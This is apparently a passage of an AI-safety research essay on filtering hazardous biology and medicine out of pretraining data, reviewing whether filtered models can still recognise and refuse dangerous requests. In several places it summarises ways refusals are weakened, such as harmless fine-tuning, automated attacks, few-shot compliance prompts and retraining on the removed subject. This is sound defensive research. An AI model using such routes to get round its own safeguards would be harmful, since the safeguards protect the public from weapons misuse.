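Comparing scores on WMDP-Bio's existing topics would be an easy first test, but a noisy one. If the 868 questions in the first version were split evenly, each topic would have about 145. A score near 40% on 145 questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of nearly 6 points if their errors are independent. That is large compared with the strong filter's effect on the whole test, which was less than 8 points. With 500 questions per step, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 3 points. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could run such a test without paying for training.

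### Documents and tokens

Most documents contain more than one kind of knowledge. A history of a weapons program may have ten pages of politics and a paragraph of chemistry, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or delete all of it.

Rathi and Radford measured how much this matters for medicine. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so deleting them would remove as much other text as medical text. It would also leave a lot of medicine behind. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so at least 59% must contain some medicine and still pass the filter.

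Token filtering deals with both problems. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model on them, while removal replaces them with placeholders. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with 3% to 50% of tokens filtered. When token filtering and document filtering made models equally worse at predicting medical text, token filtering did less damage to their prediction of biology papers.

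Token filtering can also reduce a model's ability in the forget domain much more than document filtering does. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On exam questions, token filtering reduced biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine.

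This thoroughness is a problem for premise 3. The scattered mentions that survive a document filter are a likely source of concept-level knowledge, and a token filter removes those too. The difference shows in how four versions of the 1.8-billion-parameter model answered a question about how adults usually get botulism:

| Training data | Answer, in summary | What the model still knows |
|---|---|---|
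| Unfiltered | From food contaminated with a toxin-producing bacterium | What it is, what it does and its general cause |
| Document filtering | From contaminated food, with the wrong microbes blamed | That it is a foodborne illness |
| Token filtering, loss masking | From bullying, peer pressure and social media | That it is something bad that people develop |
| Token filtering, removal | From cells dividing into larger cells | That it is a condition of the body |

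The answer about bullying would suit bulimia better than botulism. Rathi and Radford did not count psychiatry as medicine, so text about eating disorders presumably stayed in the corpus, and the model may have confused the two words. A model with this gap could hardly tell from the word "botulism" alone that a request concerned a dangerous toxin. It would have to rely on the rest of the request's wording, or on refusal training that taught it to decline unfamiliar subjects.

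Document filtering also did some damage. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model answered that a cold occurs when the temperature drops below 40°F. But it gave a roughly sensible answer about treating a blood clot in an artery. The published sample has only five questions, and the models are small by current standards, so the damage in a larger model could be quite different.

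The botulism answers also don't show that filters have to destroy concepts, because Rathi and Radford meant to remove those concepts. Their definition of medicine covers symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and disease in general, and their labeling method tries to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They targeted the whole subject, whereas premise 3 requires a filter that separates what botulism is from how to produce the toxin. Token filtering is precise enough to do this, even by removing only the second half of a sentence, if someone can label which tokens to remove.

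Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds tokens related to medical knowledge, when the ideal filter would find the tokens that make a model more capable. They suggest estimating how much each piece of training text contributes to a capability and filtering on that, which none of these experiments tried. For weapons, such a filter might keep a sentence that says an agent is deadly, because it adds little to anyone's ability to make the agent. Some text also improves a capability without containing any obvious knowledge of the subject, and a filter that looks for such knowledge would miss it.

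A developer could also filter out the whole subject and teach the model the concepts afterward. Rathi and Radford found that filtering matters most early in training, and that starting it 40% of the way through made it roughly ten times less effective. They conclude that a developer could efficiently teach a filtered model the missing content later. They propose this as a way to restore the full subject for trusted users, but it might also work with a small set of vetted articles on what various hazards are and why they are dangerous. WMDP-Bio would be a poor test of the result, since even false biology raised scores on it.

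### Removable modules

Filtering produces one model with fixed gaps in its knowledge. A developer who also wants a version for a vetted laboratory has to train it separately or teach the missing subject back. Gradient routing avoids this extra training. In ordinary training, each prediction leads to small corrections throughout the network. Gradient routing applies the corrections from hazardous text only to chosen parts of the network, which the developer can later delete. Rathi and Radford credit the approach to Cloud and colleagues (2024) and to Shilov and colleagues (2025), whose paper is called *Beyond Data Filtering*.

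Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method called GRAM, developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the network and divides them into modules, one for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on general text, it learns in the usual way. When it trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module changes. Deleting that module afterwards removes what the model learned from the virology text.

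The researchers first tested GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic, and then on a mix of web text, code and scientific papers. The second experiment had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 configurations. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and it didn't reduce general performance. Restoring the knowledge with a small amount of malicious training data was about as hard in either case. These results held at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between having a module on and having it off widened as the models grew. Anthropic calls the work preliminary and has not used GRAM in any production model.

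These results are all based on how well the models predict the next token, and Anthropic lists the lack of tests on real tasks as a limitation. For premise 3, this measure has the same flaw as a total score on WMDP-Bio, because it cannot distinguish whether a model that predicts virology papers badly has lost the laboratory methods, the basic concepts or both.

The labels determine what goes into the module. What the model learns from a newspaper article about an epidemic stays in the main network if the article is labeled as general text, but is removed with the module if it is labeled as virology. Labeling errors may matter less than they do for filtering. Rathi and Radford note that gradient routing could in principle cope with imperfect labels, because the model would learn to sort text for itself. That would help to move unlabeled protocols into the module, but unlabeled general descriptions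 of a hazard might end up there too, and the model would lose those concepts when the module is removed.

Modules would allow a cleaner test of recognition than comparing two separately trained models, because a researcher could ask the same network both concept and operational questions with a module on and then off. A developer could also keep the module in a copy of the model that only screens requests and delete it from the copy that answers them.

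Anthropic also warns that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including filtering and modules, can separate them cleanly. The entanglement probably begins with explanations of general mechanisms. If a developer keeps an explanation of why a disease spreads easily so that the model can recognize a dangerous request, that explanation also gives a small hint to someone who wants the disease to spread further.

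## Evidence for the objection from toxic-text filtering

The best experimental support for the ignorance objection comes from research on toxic language, meaning insults, threats, slurs and obscenity. Researchers found that filtering out such language makes models worse at recognizing it. The experiments with weapons filters did not include a similar test of whether a filtered model gets worse at recognizing hazardous requests.

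### Less toxic text, weaker detection

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters to see how the choice of pretraining text affects them. For the toxicity experiments, they scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums. They removed all documents above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. They also tried removing the documents with the lowest scores instead.

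They then measured two abilities. For toxic generation, they gave each model prompts and measured how often it continued them with toxic text. For identification, they fine-tuned the model on labeled examples of hateful and offensive language and had it classify new ones. These are the results for C4, a large collection of web pages, relative to a model trained on all of it:

| Text removed | Text kept | Identification | Toxic generation |
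|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation but made the model worse at identifying toxicity. On the Pile, a more varied corpus, the same threshold reduced toxic generation by 31.1% and identification by 2.7%.

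Seeing less variety doesn't seem to be the main reason a model trained on 61% of a corpus does worse. On the Pile, the filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed 19% of the text and lowered identification by 1.6%, while removing the code and mathematics, also 19% of the text, raised it by 0.2%.

The 5.2% drop is an average over four tests, and most of it came from two rounds of DynaHate, an adversarial collection designed to be hard for classifiers. Scores there fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. On the other two tests, the model lost less than two points. The strictly filtered model could still identify ordinary abuse but had more trouble with the difficult cases. That is a bad sign for recognizing weapons requests, because someone who wants help with a weapon has a reason to disguise the request.

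The loss also persisted after fine-tuning on labeled examples, so a developer can't assume that post-training will make up for everything a filter removes. However, Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each filter, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The steady decline as the filter gets stricter is stronger evidence than any single result.

They recommend using pretraining to make models good at identifying toxicity, even if that means keeping toxic text, because developers can reduce toxic generation afterward. This advice resembles Wu's plan for an anti-racist model.

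It is less clear which part of the removed text the models needed. Perspective API gives high scores to many books, because novels contain swearing, sex and cruelty. Books are only 7% of the Pile, but removing them lowered identification by 1.3%. A novel about bigotry contains slurs but also shows who they hurt and why. Losing that context may have lowered the filtered models' identification more than losing the slurs did.

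### A clearer internal signal

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained Olmo-1B models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed, raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models at each step. Toxicity detection improved as the share of 4chan increased.

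Their explanation is that toxic data gives the model a less entangled linear representation of toxicity. As a network processes text, its activations form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. A concept has a linear representation if one direction in that space corresponds to it, so that more toxic text lies further along the toxicity direction. A network usually has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

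Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of concept i, and the dot product of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

For example, suppose a network has to fit three concepts into a plane. If it spaces their lines evenly, 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If it puts two of them 20 degrees apart and the third 80 degrees from both, the third has an entanglement of only 0.17, while the first two have 0.94. A change along the third direction would barely affect the other concepts, but a change along either of the first two would strongly affect the other.

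Li and colleagues measured entanglement directly only in a toy network, which had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. When they made some of the patterns rare in the training data, those patterns became more entangled than the rest. Adding more examples of the rare patterns reduced their entanglement to about the average of the others.

Nobody can list all the concepts in Olmo-1B, so researchers studied it with linear probes. They fitted a probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, and tested how well it separated toxic from harmless statements. In the model trained with 25% 4chan data, the probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate, and more heads had highly accurate probes. This shows that toxicity was easier to detect in the activations, but it doesn't measure how much toxicity overlaps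 with other concepts.

The practical benefit appeared when they tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which shifts the activations of selected heads away from toxicity while the model writes. Results for a model trained only on clean text and one trained with 10% 4chan were:

| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity of output (0 to 100) | Error in predicting ordinary text |
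|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean data. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean-data model under strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. The advantage was largest at about 10% toxic data and shrank at higher proportions.

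These results support the claim that toxic data can help with later control, but they are weaker evidence about entanglement. If toxicity overlapped less with other concepts in the model trained on toxic data, strong steering should do less damage to that model. Instead, it raised the error by 0.61 in that model and by 0.28 in the clean one.

The benefit also depended on the training method. With DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one with 10% toxic data. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap was less than two points.

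Rathi and Radford cite both papers as finding that filtering makes it harder to elicit correct refusals, which goes a little beyond the experiments. Longpre and colleagues tested classification, and Li and colleagues mostly measured how toxic a model's own writing was. Li and colleagues came closest to testing refusal when they ran an automated attack using 200 harmful prompts. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the model trained with toxic data. With so few prompts, the difference is only about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance.

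### Explaining harm instead of showing it

*Safety Pretraining* tested compliance with harmful requests more directly. Its researchers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. Each model then received safety training, followed by fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. The attack success rate is how often the model complied with harmful requests at the end:

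| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles teaching moral lessons | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model comply more often, as we would expect if the ignorance objection were right. *Safety Pretraining* suggests that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them.

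But these figures may reflect how durable the refusals were more than whether the models recognized harmful requests. Before the mathematics training, attack success rates were near zero for both the model pretrained on unfiltered text and the one with the full set of safety measures. Refusals can also wear off while recognition remains, as happened in the models from *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*.

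The rewritten text is the most useful part of the experiment for judging the objection. A language model turned potentially harmful web pages into lectures, podcasts, conversations and other formats that explain why the material is harmful. One original page showed a souvenir postcard of a lynching, with a caption and almost no explanation. In the rewrite, a parent tells a child what lynchings were and how racism led to them.

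Rewriting replaces raw examples with concept-level knowledge of harm. It lowered the attack success rate by ten points, to below the rate for unfiltered text, even though the model was trained on none of the original pages scored 1 or higher. *Safety Pretraining* credits the moral lessons with the largest gain, but its own figures show that they lowered the rate by a further 5.1 points, about half as much as the rewriting did. However, the lessons were added last, when there was less room for improvement.

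This result undermines the strongest version of the objection, that a model has to read harmful material to learn to refuse it. These models did better with explanations than with the originals, which is encouraging for the idea of filtering out technical papers on weapons and teaching the model the concepts from vetted articles.

However, rewriting also added text in various new styles, so the explanations may not be the only cause of the improvement. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewrites toxic text to remove the toxicity while preserving the meaning. The rewritten corpus made models much less toxic, with little effect on other tasks. Comparing how this method and rewriting that explains the harm each affect refusal would help show whether the explanations matter.

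Rewriting weapons text would also need more care than rewriting racist text. *Safety Pretraining* instructed its rewriting model to preserve essential facts and to make each sentence safe when read in isolation. But every sentence in a laboratory protocol can be harmless in isolation, and the protocol's essential facts are what the developer wants to remove.

### Propensities and precise facts

Filtering seems to work well against weapons knowledge but badly against toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing propensities, the ways a model tends to behave, from precise facts, which come from few documents. A model doesn't need such facts to be abusive or to try to answer a harmful request, and it can learn that behavior from text throughout the corpus.

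O'Brien and colleagues tested part of this idea on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning that teaches compliance with harmful requests, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that include examples of an assistant complying. They take this as evidence that filtering may be a poor safeguard against behavior that doesn't depend on precise information.

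The comparison with the paper's biology results is loose because the two sets of models differed in size, training data and post-training. The paper presents the distinction as speculation and cautions that results from such small models may not hold for large ones.

Even if they are right, the distinction only partly answers the ignorance objection. It implies that filtering can keep a model from knowing how to make a weapon. But refusing a request is a propensity, so by the same reasoning a model may still need to understand harm to refuse reliably. A filtered model might comply with a weapons request but give a wrong answer. The reply to the objection therefore needs premise 2, that concept-level knowledge provides enough understanding for refusal.

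### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford offer another explanation that directly concerns recognition. A toxic sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words. For example, a model trained on filtered text has learned the word "animals" from nature writing, but may have rarely encountered it as an insult to an ethnic group. To recognize the insult, the model has to identify how the word is being used, and the filter has removed the examples that would have taught it to do so.

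Unlike toxic text, a technical subject has its own vocabulary. If a filter removes the subject thoroughly, its terms become unfamiliar to the model, and refusal training only has to teach the model to decline questions that contain unfamiliar terms. This is much easier than judging whether a familiar word is toxic in context.

This explanation is also a conjecture, but it fits their medical experiments, in which filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. If all medical terms are equally unfamiliar to a model, it can't use unfamiliarity to tell one branch of medicine from another.

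If the explanation holds for weapons, a model could learn to refuse questions full of technical terms that were removed from its training data, but it would also refuse harmless questions that use them. It would tend to miss hazardous requests in everyday language, unless it had learned to recognize them in some other way. The prediction is weaker for document filters, because these leave scattered mentions that make the terms more familiar to the model.

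The two explanations can be extended to cases that neither paper tested:

| Filtered text | Would filtering prevent the behavior, according to O'Brien and colleagues? | Could the model easily learn to recognize the subject, according to Rathi and Radford? |
|---|---|---|
| Insults in everyday words | No, because being abusive takes no precise facts | No, because the words are familiar |
| Abuse in one forum's private slang | No, for the same reason | Yes, because the slang is unfamiliar |
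| Technical papers on viruses | Yes, because the facts are precise and come from few documents | Yes, because the terms are unfamiliar |
| Instructions for an obscure card trick, in everyday words | Yes, because the facts are precise and come from few documents | No, because the words are familiar |

The card trick would make a good harmless experiment. Researchers could filter out the instructions for a set of obscure tricks, then train the model to refuse questions about how those tricks work while still answering questions about card games. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the model would be unable to explain the tricks. It would also have trouble telling which questions to refuse if Rathi and Radford are right, because words like "deal", "cut" and "shuffle" appear in both kinds. A model could have the same trouble with a weapons request written in plain language, or in terms that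 ordinary biology also uses.

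## Refusal after medical knowledge is filtered out

Rathi and Radford ran the most direct test of the ignorance objection so far. They took models that had learned very little medicine, trained them to refuse health questions, and compared them with a model trained on all the medical text. One of the filtered models refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, the opposite of what the objection predicts. But the result depended heavily on how they filtered the text. It also raised the possibility that a filtered model refuses whatever is unfamiliar, and such a model may not recognize what it is refusing.

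### Four versions of one model

Rathi and Radford trained one unfiltered version of each model and three filtered ones. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "She caught botulism at the picnic", and the classifier flags only the word "botulism":

| Version | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | The whole sentence | Every word |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Every word except "botulism" |
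| Token removal | "She caught [blank] at the picnic" | Every word except the blank |
| Document filtering | The whole sentence if the page passes the filter, otherwise nothing | Every word it reads |

Loss masking keeps the sentence intact, which helps the model learn its ordinary words. But the model can still learn something about botulism from the surrounding words, such as that people catch it at picnics. Removal prevents this, but the model then trains on sentences with missing words.

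All the models trained on educational web pages, because in early trials with ordinary web text even the largest unfiltered models did badly on medical tests, which would have left little for a filter to remove. The 1.8-billion-parameter models were then trained for chat on 460,000 examples. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered versions scored about as well as guessing. When the models answered consumer health questions in their own words, a larger language model judged the token-filtered versions correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. These models were much closer to ignorant than those of Lee and colleagues.

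### Spotting medical words

Rathi and Radford tested whether the filtered models could still detect medical text by training a linear probe on each model's activations, using about two million tokens labeled as medical or non-medical. Probes on the filtered models did only slightly worse than probes on the unfiltered ones. The gap was larger for small token-filtered models, but it closed as the models grew.

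A model can therefore be nearly useless at medicine and still have activations that distinguish medical text from other text. It is less clear what the probes detected. The model might process "thrombus" differently because it has some concept of illness, or because the word was rare in its training data and it processes the word poorly. A probe could use either difference, and its labels would link that difference to medicine even if the model does not.

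### Learning to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested refusal by fine-tuning the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions in a single sentence and answer general instructions normally. The health questions came from HealthSearchQA, a set of questions people often type into search engines, and the general instructions came from Alpaca. The two sets are phrased similarly, which makes them harder to tell apart by phrasing alone. The researchers then tested the models on held-out questions from both sets and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which replies were refusals. They repeated the refusal training three times.

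In a variant of the experiment, the models learned to produce one special token in place of a written refusal.

| Version | Written refusals, health questions | Written refusals, ordinary questions | Refusal token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Loss masking | Slightly below baseline | No notable refusals | About the same as baseline on health questions |
| Token removal | About twice the baseline | No notable increase | Well above baseline on health questions |
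| Document filtering | Slightly above its own rate on ordinary questions | Almost as high as on health questions | Slightly below baseline on health questions, with few refusals of ordinary ones |

The doubled rate can't exceed 100%, so the unfiltered model refused at most about half of the questions. That is a poor result for a model that had just trained on examples of exactly this task. The refusal training may have been too light, and the unfiltered model might catch up with more of it.

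The unfiltered model seems to have recognized medical content, since probes could identify medical tokens in its activations at least as well as in the filtered models'. It may have refused less because it had good answers to give. Chat training had taught it to answer questions, and refusal training had to override that. The token-removal model had few useful answers about medicine, so refusal training had less to override. The loss-masked model complicates this explanation, because it also had few correct answers but refused no more than the unfiltered model. However, its wrong answers were fluent, such as the claim that botulism comes from bullying, and a model may refuse less when it can answer fluently, even if incorrectly.

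If competition explains the doubled rate, filtering out medical knowledge makes refusal easier to teach but doesn't make hazards easier to recognize. That would help developers, but it wouldn't support premise 2, that concept-level knowledge is enough for recognition.

The document-filtered model learned to refuse requests but couldn't tell which ones it should refuse. This may be because the document filter let through many scattered mentions of medicine, which left the model partly familiar with medical vocabulary. The unfiltered model could rely on its knowledge of medicine, and the token-removal model could rely on medical words being unfamiliar. Both cues were weaker for the document-filtered model.

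That can't be the whole explanation, because the same treatment led to few refusals of ordinary questions when the models used the special token. If the models couldn't tell the two kinds of question apart, they should have failed in both formats. Written refusals probably cause some of the trouble. They begin with common words that can also begin an ordinary answer, so training a model to write them may affect its other replies, whereas the special token has no other use. Chance could also play a part, because the three repetitions cover only the refusal training, and there seems to have been just one pretrained model of this size for each filter.

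A refusal token has the further advantage that a developer can calibrate its probability and compare it with the threshold for refusing.

### Neurology and infectious disease

To test whether filtered models rely on unfamiliarity, Rathi and Radford examined whether they could make distinctions within medicine. They took text from the neurology and infectious disease sections of medRxiv, where medical researchers post papers before peer review, and fitted probes to models with 61 million parameters.

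All the models distinguished these subfields from non-medical text about equally well, but the token-filtered models were much worse than the unfiltered and document-filtered models at distinguishing the subfields from each other. The unfamiliarity explanation predicts this pattern.

For weapons, this kind of recognition would help a model refuse a whole subject, but not pick out the dangerous part of it. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several forget domains, but say it is enough for a model that only has to refuse questions it cannot answer.

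The problem would shrink if the filter removed only the dangerous part of a subject such as virology, because then the unfamiliar questions would mostly be the dangerous ones. But mistakes in the filter would still lead to mistakes in what the model refuses. For example, the word list that O'Brien and colleagues used contains "inactivated vaccine". If their filter made that term unfamiliar enough, a model that refuses unfamiliar terms would also refuse a parent who asks what an inactivated vaccine is.

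The subfield result comes from the smallest models in the comparison. The gap in distinguishing medical from non-medical tokens closed as models got larger, and the subfield gap might too.

### Unfamiliar words or surviving concepts

Alternatively, a filtered model may still learn roughly what illness is from the remaining text, and refuse health questions because it recognizes them as health questions. This explanation would be much more favorable to premise 2.

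The filtered corpus still contained material the model could learn from. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine leaves out public health, epidemiology, pregnancy, childcare and health policy, so a report about how an outbreak affected schools might largely stay in the corpus. Their best classifier also disagrees with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Language models can learn from small amounts of text. GPT-2, an early model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

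The filtered models' answers also contain traces of general knowledge about illness. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the token-removal model said yes and recommended prevention and care, including regular lung cleaning and keeping the lung out of the sun. When asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, it talked about therapy as if the disease were an emotional problem. The model identified both as things people get treated for, but it may have inferred this from the words "cured" and "corrected" in the questions.

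The refusal rates fit unfamiliarity with medical words better than they fit surviving concepts. The loss-masked model refused health questions about half as often as the model trained with removal. If surviving concepts were responsible, it should have refused more often, because loss masking lets a model read medical words in context. Recognizing a question depends on reading it, and medical words are new to a model only after removal. The loss-masked model had read them many times, although it was never trained to predict them.

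Researchers have seen models react to the form of a word in a related setting, unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose a piece of knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes a model that had learned to answer "No idea" about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The researchers then asked it ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger". The model worked "No" into its replies to six of the ten when the word had a capital letter and to two of the ten when it didn't, although the subject of the questions was the same in both cases.

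A model may refuse a question because it doesn't know the answer or because the answer is dangerous, and these can also be separate behaviors inside the model. They are hard to compare in ordinary chat models because they come from different training stages. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) therefore trains both into the same models under one procedure. Teaching safety refusals first tended to suppress answers in general, while teaching knowledge refusals first preserved the models' abilities. Researchers could train a filtered model in a similar way and check whether its refusals of health questions internally resemble knowledge refusals or safety refusals.

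The difference matters for security because a refusal that depends on unfamiliarity might disappear once a user explains the strange word in plain language. An attacker might also remove the refusal by fine-tuning the model on the missing subject, which would restore the knowledge at the same time. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering and refusal training can reinforce each other, but this effect would be weaker if the same attack defeated both.

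### Separating the two explanations

The refusal experiment can't settle the question because its unfamiliar questions were nearly all medical and its ordinary questions were mostly familiar. A model could do equally well by learning to refuse unfamiliar words or by learning to refuse medical questions.

A better experiment would remove two unrelated subjects, such as medicine and sailing. The researchers would train the model to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, without showing it any questions about sailing. They would then test it on four kinds of question:

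| Type of question | Example | If the model refuses unfamiliar words | If the model refuses medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, technical | What is the treatment for an arterial thrombus? | Refuses | Refuses |
| Medical, everyday words | Why does my chest hurt when I climb stairs? | Answers | Refuses |
| Sailing, technical | When should I tighten the cunningham? | Refuses | Answers |
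| Sailing, everyday words | Why does a boat lean over in the wind? | Answers | Answers |

Real models would probably use both cues to some extent. If r₁ to r₄ are the refusal rates in the four rows, from top to bottom, the average effect of each cue is:

Unfamiliarity effect = ½[(r₁ − r₂) + (r₃ − r₄)]

Concept effect = ½[(r₁ − r₃) + (r₂ − r₄)]

Suppose the rates were 90%, 30%, 60% and 2%. Unfamiliar words would then raise the refusal rate by 59 percentage points on average, and a medical subject would raise it by 29. With 500 questions of each type, the standard error of either effect would be at most about 2.2 points, so even a modest effect of medical subject would be detectable.

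A rougher test might need no new training. HealthSearchQA probably includes some questions about pregnancy or mental health, which Rathi and Radford did not count as medicine and so did not try to remove. If a token-removal model refuses these as often as it refuses questions about heart disease, unfamiliar words can't be the main cause of the refusals. There may be too few such questions for a firm answer, and some would still contain medical terms.

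Another test would be to give a filtered model a short glossary before refusal training, with only basic definitions, such as "botulism is a dangerous illness" and "a thrombus is a blood clot." The model should then refuse more health questions if it relies on concepts, but fewer if it relies on unfamiliarity, because the glossary has made the words familiar.

This matters for developers who plan to filter out a whole subject and then teach the model the basic concepts. Teaching those concepts might weaken the cue that made refusal easy to teach, and a small amount of text could be enough. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) found that filtering delays a model's learning of a subject, but that the model learns it with a few percent of the domain tokens once training returns to unfiltered text.

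### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, filtered or not. Medicine is a less suitable stand-in for dangerous knowledge when studying refusal, but it is a reasonable one for studying what a filter removes, because it is full of specialized knowledge and closely related to biology, which a developer would want to keep.

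The experiment treated every health question as one the models should refuse and drew the questions they should answer from general instructions. It had no set of biology questions that the models should answer, although false refusals of such questions would matter most for a model filtered against biological weapons. A model that refused every question containing a Latin name could therefore have scored very well. Adding questions about photosynthesis or fruit flies would show whether the models also refuse biology questions unrelated to medicine.

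People who search for health advice, unlike those who want a weapon, have no reason to disguise their subject, so they name the disease. That name is unfamiliar to a model trained without medical knowledge.

Medicine takes up a large part of the educational web and has thousands of its own terms. Weapons science is much smaller and borrows many of its terms from ordinary chemistry and biology. Its few distinctive terms may be about as rare, even in unfiltered text, as those of falconry or bookbinding. Refusal training would have to teach a model to decline requests that use rare weapons terms but not requests that use other rare terms, and the model couldn't tell them apart by unfamiliarity alone.

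The models also trained on refusals of health questions from the same collection as the test questions. A developer can similarly write hazardous requests about known weapons and pair them with refusals. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model would refuse a kind of hazard missing from the refusal examples. Training on refusals of questions about the heart and testing on questions about teeth would be more informative.

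The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The trend in the probes suggests that larger models might recognize subjects better. They might also learn more from the few passages that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford raise this as a possible risk to filtering, because very capable models could learn the dangerous skill from a handful of examples. Those examples might also be enough to make the skill's vocabulary familiar to the model.

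### Follow-up work and weapons filters

Nobody appears to have repeated the refusal experiment since Rathi and Radford published it in February 2026. In the closest follow-up, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered medicine out of educational web pages and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Their own method pauses training every 50 steps to make the model slightly worse at predicting a sample of the removed medical documents.

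They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each filtered model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest models needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering, 0.23 million after token removal and 2.09 million after their method. This confirms that token removal is harder to undo than document filtering, but by a factor of about two, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply a factor of nearly nine for their largest models.

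Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their models predicted text and correct answers, and how quickly fine-tuning restored the missing knowledge. They did not measure refusal. Their models would be useful for testing it, because their training included some medical documents and taught them to predict those documents badly. If these models refused health questions more reliably than models trained with medical documents removed, the cue for refusal would seem to be how badly a model handles a word, since the word would no longer be new to it.

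Some released models combine a weapons filter with refusal training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with public weights whose pretraining left out certain harmful data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reused the filters from its earlier model GPT-4o and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It then trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. But without an unfiltered version that had the same refusal training, there is no way to tell from their refusals whether the filter helped or hurt.

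Filters for "harmful content" don't always target weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the training text of the language model Beam, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) also gave refusal training on bioweapons questions to models that went through unlearning. A language model wrote the questions from biomedical papers, and the researchers paired them with ten stock refusals, such as a statement that the model cannot discuss biological warfare. But an unlearned model has already read about the subject in pretraining, so its refusals don't show how a model that had never read about it would behave.

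The models that O'Brien and colleagues released are the best candidates for the missing test. They come in filtered and unfiltered versions, and the filter removed text related to real biological threats from the training data. They also have nearly four times as many parameters as Rathi and Radford's largest model. They lack instruction tuning, but other researchers could add it by giving every version the same chat training and the same examples of refusals.

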